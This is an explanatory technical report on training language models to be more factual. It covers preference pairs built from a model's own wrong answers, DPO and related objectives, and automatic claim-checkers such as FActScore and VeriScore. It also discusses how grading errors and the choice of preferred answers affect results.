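# Training language models to be factual with their own wrong answers as negative examples

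## How preference training works and what counts as a factual error

A language model writes by sampling from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations of a text, so it can give different answers to the same question, some of them false. Preference training adjusts a model using comparisons between answers. In one version, researchers sample a model's answers, find the false ones, and train the model to prefer better answers.

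Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" eight times and answers Canberra five times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. A checker, which might be a person, a reference work or another model, marks the Sydney and Melbourne answers as wrong. Each wrong answer goes into a *preference pair*, a record that holds the prompt, a chosen answer ("Canberra") and a rejected answer (such as "Sydney"). The rejected answer is a *self-generated negative* because it came from the model that is about to be trained. Training on "Oslo" as the rejected answer would probably achieve little, since the model hardly ever says Oslo but says Sydney a quarter of the time.

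### Why imitation does not penalise a fluent falsehood

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, then trains it to imitate example answers, so that it replies to a question where a pretrained model might carry on with more questions. Both stages minimise the same kind of loss. *TruthRL* (2025), a paper on rewarding truthful answers, uses the standard form for SFT, which amounts to

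$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of examples, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The loss is low when the model gives the example answers high probability.

"Sydney" does not appear in that formula. Its probability falls when the probability of "Canberra" rises, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss lowers it no more than it lowers the probability of any other continuation that was equally likely, true or false. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of preference training, lists among the limits of SFT that it neither penalises hallucinations nor learns from negative feedback.

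The loss can even favour the less truthful of two models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" One model almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?", which is correct and suitably uncertain. Another spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica. The first model gets a very high loss if the training text is worded any other way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the text is "Paris", and the first model gives that exact string a probability of one in a million while the second gives it one in fifty. Their losses are about 13.8 and 3.9, so the second model scores much better, even though it will name a wrong birthplace 49 times out of 50 if the rest of its probability is on other cities.

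Cleaner data would not remove the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proved that a model fitted well to error-free text will still produce errors on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would fit the text badly, and pretraining optimises for fit.

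John Schulman of OpenAI made a further argument about SFT in a talk, and Goldberg (2023) wrote it out at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. The person who writes the example answers cannot see which facts the model has already learned. If the model has learned the fact, imitation strengthens a useful link between question and answer, but if it hasn't, imitation trains it to produce a confident answer anyway. If that behaviour generalises, the model has learned to make things up. Goldberg argues that reinforcement learning avoids this because the model produces its own answers and the invented ones tend to score badly.

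Experiments give better support to the claim that fine-tuning on new facts causes errors than to the claim that it does so by teaching a model to answer regardless of what it has learned. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small open models on a mixture of known and new facts. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. To find the cause, they taught a model facts about invented places. Names that resembled real ones ("Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena) lowered accuracy by up to 39 points with a million new facts, while random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at any scale. If a learned habit of answering regardless were the cause, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy substantially. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones.

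But they count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Goldberg's argument is about questions the model could never answer, and for those, nothing in the loss favours declining to answer.

Negative feedback has to target factual errors to make a model more factual. One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) hallucinated less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that this was true only at the largest model size. Either way, the feedback in that paper recorded which answer people preferred. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the question is about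 Australia's capital, a judge may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra".

### From preference pairs to a trained model

Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (winner and loser). Most preference training starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

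$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are short for the hidden scores $r^*(x,y_1)$ and $r^*(x,y_2)$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, stresses: add the same constant to both and nothing changes. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

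Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers fit a stand-in, the *reward model* $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where the average runs over a set of preference pairs and $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead in score. If the reward model scores "Canberra" two points above "Sydney", the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it has them the other way round, the loss is 2.13.

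Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. In this role the language model goes by the name *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

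Here $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only the prompts. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates because they are very different from the answers it was fitted to.

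This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $r$ is whatever reward is in use and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. So if "Canberra" scores one point more than "Sydney", the optimal policy multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$. That is a factor of about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

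Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry model and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, since both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

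The average again runs over preference pairs, and $\rho(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the log-probability of answer $y$.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from "Sydney" towards "Canberra" relative to the reference model. The gradient determines how strongly each pair changes the policy.

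The algorithms need different inputs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs prompts, a source of rewards such as a reward model, the reference model, and a second trained network, the value model, that predicts the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs prompts, a source of rewards, and several sampled answers per prompt. It uses the average reward of those answers in place of the value model's prediction. DPO needs a finished set of preference pairs and the reference model.

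PPO and GRPO are *on-policy*, which means they learn from answers the current policy has just produced. DPO in its basic form is *offline*, so a wrong answer in its training data, such as "Sydney", may be a mistake the model has already stopped making. In theory, DPO and reward-based training share an optimum, but with limited data and imperfect reward models they may produce different policies.

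InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, a reward model and PPO was the standard recipe in 2022. Lambert's September 2026 edition describes preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and, in many recent models, distillation of specialised teacher models into one.

### What counts as a factual error

None of these formulas contains a term for truth. The method can teach a model about facts only through the labels, so it matters what the labeller counts as an error.

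*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition of *hallucination* has shifted and notes that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. Here the word means a false statement of fact that the model presents as true, which is close to the "plausible falsehoods" of Kalai and colleagues. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it for output inconsistent with the training data or with the user's input. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is later asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. *HalluLens* classifies this answer as a factual error but not a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned, whereas under the definition used here it is both.

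*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines *abstention* as "the refusal to answer a query" and includes partial cases, such as a reply that claims not to know and then guesses. The survey also counts refusals on grounds of harm, whereas factuality training targets the "I don't know" that reflects missing knowledge. The two may be hard to separate inside a model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identified patterns of internal activity for abstaining because of ambiguity, missing knowledge or safety, and found that strengthening or weakening one also affected the others.

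Ordinary accuracy scores treat an abstention like a false statement, although it is not one. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy. This can only be judged over many answers, so a model that gives Australia's capital as "Sydney, but I'm only 30% sure" is wrong but could still be perfectly calibrated.

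Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly and 20 incorrectly, abstains on 10, and states 95% confidence in every answer. Its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, or 22% of the questions it attempted. It is right on 78% of its attempts, so it is overconfident by about 17 percentage points. If training then makes it abstain on ten of the questions it used to get wrong, its hallucination rate drops to 10% of all questions, or 12.5% of attempts, even though it has learned no new facts.

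Contradicting a supplied document is different from stating a falsehood. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. When asked where the document says the games took place, the model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document. Training a model to be faithful to documents requires different data and tests, and this report covers only what a model states from its own knowledge.

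Such statements appear in both short and long answers. A short factual question has one answer, and a checker can usually mark a reply as right, wrong or an abstention. A long answer, such as a biography of Yo-Yo Ma or a paragraph on the symptoms of a stroke, mixes true statements with false ones. Tian and colleagues therefore split it into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one fact, and score the answer by the share that are correct. When the claims are checked against reference texts, this share is called *factual precision*. An answer with 17 supported claims out of 20 has a factual precision of 85%. In a preference pair, the answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. The chosen biography may therefore contain false claims, and the rejected one may contain true claims that training makes less likely along with the rest.

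## Sampling answers and identifying the wrong ones

Building the dataset involves choosing prompts, sampling several answers to each, grading the answers and keeping the grades, in that order. Sampling takes little more than computer time. Grading is harder, and it determines which statements the model will learn to avoid.

### Prompts and samples

The grading method limits which prompts can be used. Tian and colleagues wanted to check answers against Wikipedia, so they used only people and medical conditions that have a Wikipedia page. Their training set had one request for a short biography of each of 288 people and six questions about each of 150 conditions.

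Prompts also have to call for facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, counted about two checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and about three per hundred sentences in its stories. Some developers therefore filter their prompts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including FLAME, which first sorts instructions into those that ask for facts and those that don't.

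The *temperature* setting controls how varied the samples are. At 1.0, each answer appears about as often as the model's probabilities imply. For a single-token answer, a temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives Canberra 62.5%, Sydney 25% and Melbourne 12.5%, as in the example of the eight samples. At a temperature of 0.5, those shares become 83%, 13% and 3%. Tian and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which produces more errors than a lower temperature would, including some that the model would otherwise rarely make.

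The number of samples matters most for questions the model usually gets right. If it answers such a question wrong 10% of the time, four samples have a 34% chance of including a wrong answer, and 30 samples have a 96% chance. Tian and colleagues drew ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, drew 30 answers per prompt, at temperatures of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, drew only four per prompt, but used 4,000 prompts.

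### Grading short answers

The simplest grader checks whether the answer matches a reference answer letter by letter. This takes little compute but leads to obvious mistakes. If the reference is "Canberra", an exact match rejects "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". A looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference also accepts "Not Canberra but Sydney". FAITH, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, reverses the looser rule and accepts any answer that appears inside the reference. They give this as one reason FAITH pulls a model towards one-word answers.

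Comparing meanings works better than comparing letters. Zhang and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to judge whether one text implies another, and counted an answer as correct only if it and the reference implied each other. This method handles paraphrases, but it may reject a correct answer that adds a detail the reference doesn't imply.

A larger model can also grade answers directly. With the grading prompt for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "not attempted" label keeps abstentions from entering the data as false statements. But the labels depend on which model does the grading. When Amatya and colleagues regraded answers with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Answers on TruthfulQA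 run to a sentence or two, which probably leaves more room for disagreement than a short answer such as a name.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography has no single reference answer, and a verdict on the whole text would not show which facts are unsupported. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies combined supported and unsupported facts, so their procedure, also called FActScore, checks atomic claims instead of whole sentences.

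1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. A retrieval program finds passages in Wikipedia that bear on each claim.
3. A second model reads the passages and the claim, followed by "True or False?", and its more probable reply becomes the label.
4. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, which is the answer's factual precision.

Human annotation cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. At that price, annotating Tian and colleagues' 2,880 training biographies would have cost more than $11,000, so they used the automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a small Llama model judged them.

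Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2% for their automatic scores, but this is the error in the average score over a whole set of biographies, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. In their tests, ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately, yet a checker built on a smaller Llama model often came closer to the true average because its mistakes were not skewed in either direction. A preference pair depends on the scores of two particular answers, so mistakes have much less chance to cancel. Tian and colleagues had people rate a small sample of their SFT model's answers. FActScore rated the biographies 67% correct, while people rated them 58% correct. For medical answers, FActScore gave 53% and people gave 66%.

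FActScore also fits biographies better than other kinds of text. Its extraction step leaves pronouns unresolved, so a claim may begin "His notable film credits include", which is hard to look up. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), adds one step that rewrites vague references and another that drops irrelevant claims, then checks the rest with Google Search. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance step also dropped claims worth checking, and that its extraction step produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". The extraction step also turned a passage about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Such overlap lets one fact count several times.

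Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. The extracting model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, which is usually enough context to replace a pronoun such as "his" with a name. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results. In 360 comparisons between the lists of claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE, human raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore's stages, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

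Factual precision alone favours answers that contain very little. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision $P$ with a measure of recall. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number expected of a full answer, then

$$R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with a score of zero when $S=0$. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims across the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 17 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.65, for a score of 0.74. One with three claims, all supported, has perfect precision but scores only 0.21.

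VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Human annotators compared 320 claims with VeriScore's search results and found that the results supported 55% of them, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%. The evidence therefore contradicted only nine of the 144 unsupported claims. The rest were too vague to check or made a connection that no search result mentioned, like the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Such a claim may well be true, but a developer who treats "unsupported" as "false" will still train the model against it.

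Liu and Wang avoid part of this problem by keeping inconclusive claims separate. They train a model to state its confidence in each claim, with targets above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near zero for unsupported ones.

Wikipedia is also incomplete. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as not supported. Seven had received that label because a page omitted a fact it should have included, and three were labelling mistakes. One mislabelled claim was that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which the newspaper's page confirms but Arbore's own page omits.

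Studies differ on how much the choice of source matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search inside SAFE and reported very little effect, since the numbers of supported and unsupported claims correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But a correlation can stay high even if checking against one source consistently rejects far more claims than checking against the other. Amatya and colleagues took claims from biographies that VeriScore had checked by web search and rechecked them using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

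### Labelling without a reference

Many topics have no good reference text, so Tian and colleagues also built a labeller that relies on how consistently a model gives the same answer. If the model is well calibrated, this consistency can serve as a proxy for truth.

GPT-3.5 first turns each atomic claim into a question. The wording needs care. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might draw the answers "cello" and "basketball", and the split would come from the question's ambiguity and not from any gap in the model's knowledge, so the better question is "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B then answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match. If the groups have shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the claim's *expected confidence* is

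$$\text{EC}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i^2$$

Suppose the model is asked when Yo-Yo Ma was born, and 14 of its 20 answers are 1955 and six are 1953. The shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected confidence is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. If the model is calibrated, this is the chance that a fresh answer to the question is correct, because the model answers 1955 with probability 0.7 and is right 70% of the times it does so. The same holds for 1953 with 0.3 and 30%. A simpler variant uses the largest share, 0.7, as the confidence. In both variants, a biography's score is the average confidence over its claims.

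The formula doesn't use the year given in the biography, so a biography with the correct year, 1955, and one with 1953 both get 0.58 for that claim. These labels can steer a model away from subjects on which its answers vary, but they don't train it to produce the right year rather than the wrong one.

Consistent errors are a worse problem for labels based on self-agreement. A model that answers "Sydney" 19 times out of 20 gets an expected confidence of 0.905 on the question about Australia's capital. The model that answered "Canberra" five times out of eight gets only 0.47, though its usual answer is correct. In Tian and colleagues' training experiments, labels based on Wikipedia usually produced larger gains than labels based on self-agreement.

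Zhang and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, offered the choices "A. True" and "B. False", and used the probability of "A" as the answer's score, written $p(\text{True})$. Different answers to the same question, such as 1955 and 1953, can therefore get different scores. For a biography, they scored each atomic claim this way and averaged the scores.

The untuned model was overconfident when judging answers, so Zhang and colleagues trained it for the task. They took about 50,000 prompts based on Wikipedia and 32,500 multiple-choice questions, sampled 30 answers to each, and identified the correct ones using the comparison with reference answers described above. The model then learned to favour "A" after correct answers and "B" after incorrect ones. The finished labeller needs no reference text for a new prompt, but its training relied on tens of thousands of known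 answers.

The measure of success was the AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This is very close to the chance that a preference pair ranks the correct answer higher, so at an AUROC of 50% the pairs are no more reliable than a coin toss. For Llama 2 7B, the untuned judge reached 80% on a test of common sense, 53% on medical exam questions and 51% on TruthfulQA. Training raised these to 85%, 60% and 59%. At 59%, the wrong answer still scores higher in about two comparisons out of five. The low figures on TruthfulQA fit the worry about consistent misconceptions, since the benchmark consists of questions that people often get wrong in the same way. All these figures measure agreement with answer keys on ready-made multiple-choice options, not agreement with people who have checked the model's own free-form answers.

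Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, judging claims from memory alone, rated 82% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies as true, whereas human annotators using Wikipedia found support for 42.5%. When ChatGPT also received retrieved passages, its figure dropped to 47.6%. These models date from 2023, and newer ones have learned many more facts, but recent work still doesn't rely on the model alone to judge truth. Liu and Wang use their base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether claims are relevant, checkable and consistent with its written reasoning, but they use VeriScore to judge whether the claims are true. The base model's token probabilities were a poor substitute for VeriScore on FactBench, a set of prompts chosen because they tend to produce hallucinations. They separated the claims VeriScore accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of only 54%, compared with 69% on biographies.

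### How label errors reach the preference pairs

If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones, the damage depends on how good the model already is, as the results for 2,000 sampled answers show.

| Model's accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct share of all rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 950 | 10% |
| 80% | 160 | 380 | 30% |
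| 95% | 190 | 95 | 67% |

When a model is right 95% of the time, two thirds of the answers the grader marks wrong are actually correct. The grader is as accurate as before, but the model makes so few errors that the grader's false alarms outnumber them. A grader that was good enough for a weak model may therefore be useless for a strong one.

If each rejected answer is paired with a random accepted one, at 80% accuracy, about 69% of the pairs correctly rank a correct answer above a wrong one, and only 0.4% do the reverse. In another 29%, both answers are correct, and training on those pairs makes one correct answer less likely for no factual reason. If the two differ only in wording, the model mostly learns a preference about wording.

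Real graders, however, make systematic mistakes. VeriScore mostly errs by rejecting true claims. When Amatya and colleagues had two people audit its labels, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Suppose two biographies make 20 claims each. The first has 18 true claims, but six of them concern an early career that no search result mentions, so it scores 12. The second has 15 true claims, all well documented, so it scores 15. The second becomes the chosen answer, although it has five false claims and the first has only two. Over thousands of such pairs, the model learns to prefer claims that are easy to look up.

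A wrong reference answer does similar damage to short questions, because it reverses every pair made from that question. When two long answers have nearly equal scores, their ranking may be due to chance. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

One way to look for such problems is to have several models label the same data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) did this with four model judges and rebuilt the preference pairs from each judge's labels. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in 1.2%. This suggests that the pairs depend little on which judge is used, but it can't reveal a mistake that all four judges share.

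*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) checks the pairs after they are built. A judge model scores how far the rejected answer agrees with the chosen one on the facts, from 0 to 1, and the rejected answer counts as wrong if the score is below 0.5. Two correct biographies in different words should score close to 1, so the check finds pairs in which both answers are right. It is less useful for finding reversed pairs, in which the wrong answer was chosen, because the two answers disagree just as much in either order. The judge needs outside evidence to find those, so a second version of the score also gives it the document the question came from.

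## Choosing the answer to prefer over a wrong one

A preference pair needs a preferred answer as well as a wrong one. The preferred answer can come from five sources, and what the model learns from it depends on whether the model had already learned the fact.

| Chosen answer | If the model knows the fact | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Its own correct sample | To give the right answer more consistently | Usually nothing, because no correct sample exists |
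| A reference answer | The same, plus the wording of the reference | A new fact, or a habit of stating such facts without knowing them |
| A corrected version of the wrong answer | To change one detail and keep the rest | A new fact inside otherwise familiar text |
| A better-informed system's answer | The same facts in another system's style | Many new facts at once, or a level of detail the model can't fill truthfully |
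| An abstention | To withhold an answer it could have given | To decline |

A model can partly know a fact, though. One that answers "Canberra" in five samples out of eight has learned the fact but doesn't produce it reliably.

### The model's own correct samples

The simplest chosen answer for that model is one of its own five correct answers. Preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney" only moves probability between two answers the model already gives. Because the model wrote both, they tend to be similar in length and phrasing and to differ mainly in correctness.

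This requires at least one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. If each of $n$ samples is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting such a mixed set is

$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If the model gets a question right 25% of the time, eight samples will include both right and wrong answers about 90% of the time. At 2% or 98% accuracy, the chance is about 15%. If the model is always right or always wrong, the chance is zero no matter how many samples we draw.

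Questions the model always gets right need no correction, but when all eight answers to a question are wrong, there is none to prefer, so this method skips the questions on which the model is least reliable. Drawing more samples can help, but a question the model gets right 2% of the time needs 114 samples for a 90% chance of producing both right and wrong answers. The rare correct answer may also be luck, since a model that picks at random among 50 plausible birthplaces is right 2% of the time. Preferring that lucky guess over a wrong one rewards a true statement, but it doesn't encourage caution because both guesses are equally confident.

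Long answers mostly avoid this problem, because two biographies of the same person rarely have exactly the same factual precision. But if both answers contain the same false statement, the pair does little to correct it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness for models that write about images, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*.

### The FLAME pilot study

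A system that can look facts up could supply the missing correct answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME*, in a pilot study on biographies with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The biographies covered 500 people for training and another 183 for testing. The larger Llama 2 70B chat model wrote biographies of five of the training subjects to serve as examples in the prompt. The pretrained 7B model then wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495. It also wrote ten more of each with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt.

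They ran SFT on each set and then two versions of DPO. The first version used only the model's own unassisted biographies. They scored each person's ten biographies with FActScore and made a preference pair from every two with unequal scores, up to 45 pairs per person. The second version used retrieval-assisted biographies as the chosen answers and unassisted ones as the rejected answers, without checking the scores of individual pairs. The claim counts below are averages per biography.

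| Model | Training answers | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieval | None | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Its own | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Retrieval-assisted | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Its own, chosen and rejected | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-assisted chosen, its own rejected | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

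The biographies written with retrieval were much more accurate, but training the model to prefer them made it much less accurate. DPO on the model's own samples improved on the pretrained model by only 2.5 points.

Lin and colleagues think this is probably because the retrieval-assisted answers contain facts that are new to the model. Training it to produce them may make it more likely to state unfamiliar things in general, and at test time it has no retrieved passages to draw on. They therefore took the training answers for factual prompts from the model itself.

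Length could also explain the harm, since longer biographies offer more chances for error. The harmed model averaged 47.6 claims per biography, with 11 more wrong claims and about one fewer correct claim than the SFT model trained on retrieval-assisted answers. But it probably didn't learn to write longer biographies just by copying the length of the chosen answers. For the people in the test set, the retrieval-assisted biographies, which were the chosen side, averaged 34.5 claims, while the unassisted ones averaged 36.4.

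Style is harder to rule out as a cause. In the harmful run, every chosen answer came from one source and every rejected answer from another. Any feature that distinguishes the sources, such as more exact dates or phrasing closer to Wikipedia's, therefore differs between the chosen and rejected answers in nearly every pair, and DPO can reduce its loss by exaggerating that feature. A model that learned to imitate the style of an encyclopedia without access to one would make similar errors.

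The SFT results also suggest that unfamiliar facts explain only part of the drop. Training the model to imitate the retrieval-assisted answers scored only 2.2 points lower than training it to imitate its own. The large drop came when the model's own biographies were also used as the rejected answers. Each of those biographies contained about 14 correct claims, and training penalized all of them. In the run on the model's own samples, by contrast, the same biography could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

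A better test would restrict the retrieval-assisted biographies to facts the model can recall, or rewrite them in the model's own style. The pilot included neither control, so it shows that this pairing can do great harm but not why.

### Corrected answers

A correction keeps most of the model's text and changes only what is wrong. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, proposed a method that corrects an answer while the model is still writing it:

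1. The model writes one sentence.
2. It picks out the details that could be false, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question.
3. It answers each question with "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from memory or from retrieved evidence.
4. It corrects the details that the evidence contradicts and rewrites the sentence if the evidence is missing.
5. It checks the new sentence before writing the next one, so that an early mistake doesn't lead to others.

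A corrected draft can serve as the chosen answer. If the rejected answer is the same draft before correction, the two differ mainly in their facts, so training is less likely to reinforce differences in style. If the model has already learned the correct fact, the pair targets that specific error. If it hasn't, the correction introduces a new fact, as a reference answer would.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea with DPO on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They used 20 fresh samples per person as the rejected answers, so the two answers in a pair could differ in much more than the corrected details. The original model scored 36.8 on FActScore. Ranking pairs of its own samples, as Tian and colleagues did, raised this to 45.4. The score was 47.3 with corrections from the model's own memory and 52.8 with corrections from retrieved evidence.

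Kang and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the version of the FLAME pilot that lowered factuality, with ordinary retrieval-assisted biographies as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. Their score rose to 50.2, while the pilot's fell to 23.5. The difference is hard to explain because both studies used a 7B Llama 2 model, DPO and the same 183 test people. However, Kang and colleagues started from a chat model and Lin and colleagues from a pretrained one, and the two studies used different versions of the FActScore checker. Kang and colleagues also give no claim counts, so shorter biographies may account for some of their gain. The safest conclusion is that preferring answers from a better-informed system is risky but not always harmful.

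Another option is to correct the answer without adding obscure facts. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) describes a trained evaluator, FENCE, that revises and scores a model's answers while avoiding lesser-known facts. Training on the resulting pairs improved the FActScore of the chat version of Llama 3 8B by 14.45%. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out obscure facts.

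Corrections can also introduce a style unlike the model's own. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) discusses an earlier method in which GPT-4 rewrote both the chosen and the rejected answers so that their styles matched. This removed the difference in style within each pair, but both answers now differed from what the model would write.

### Reference answers and the stage of training

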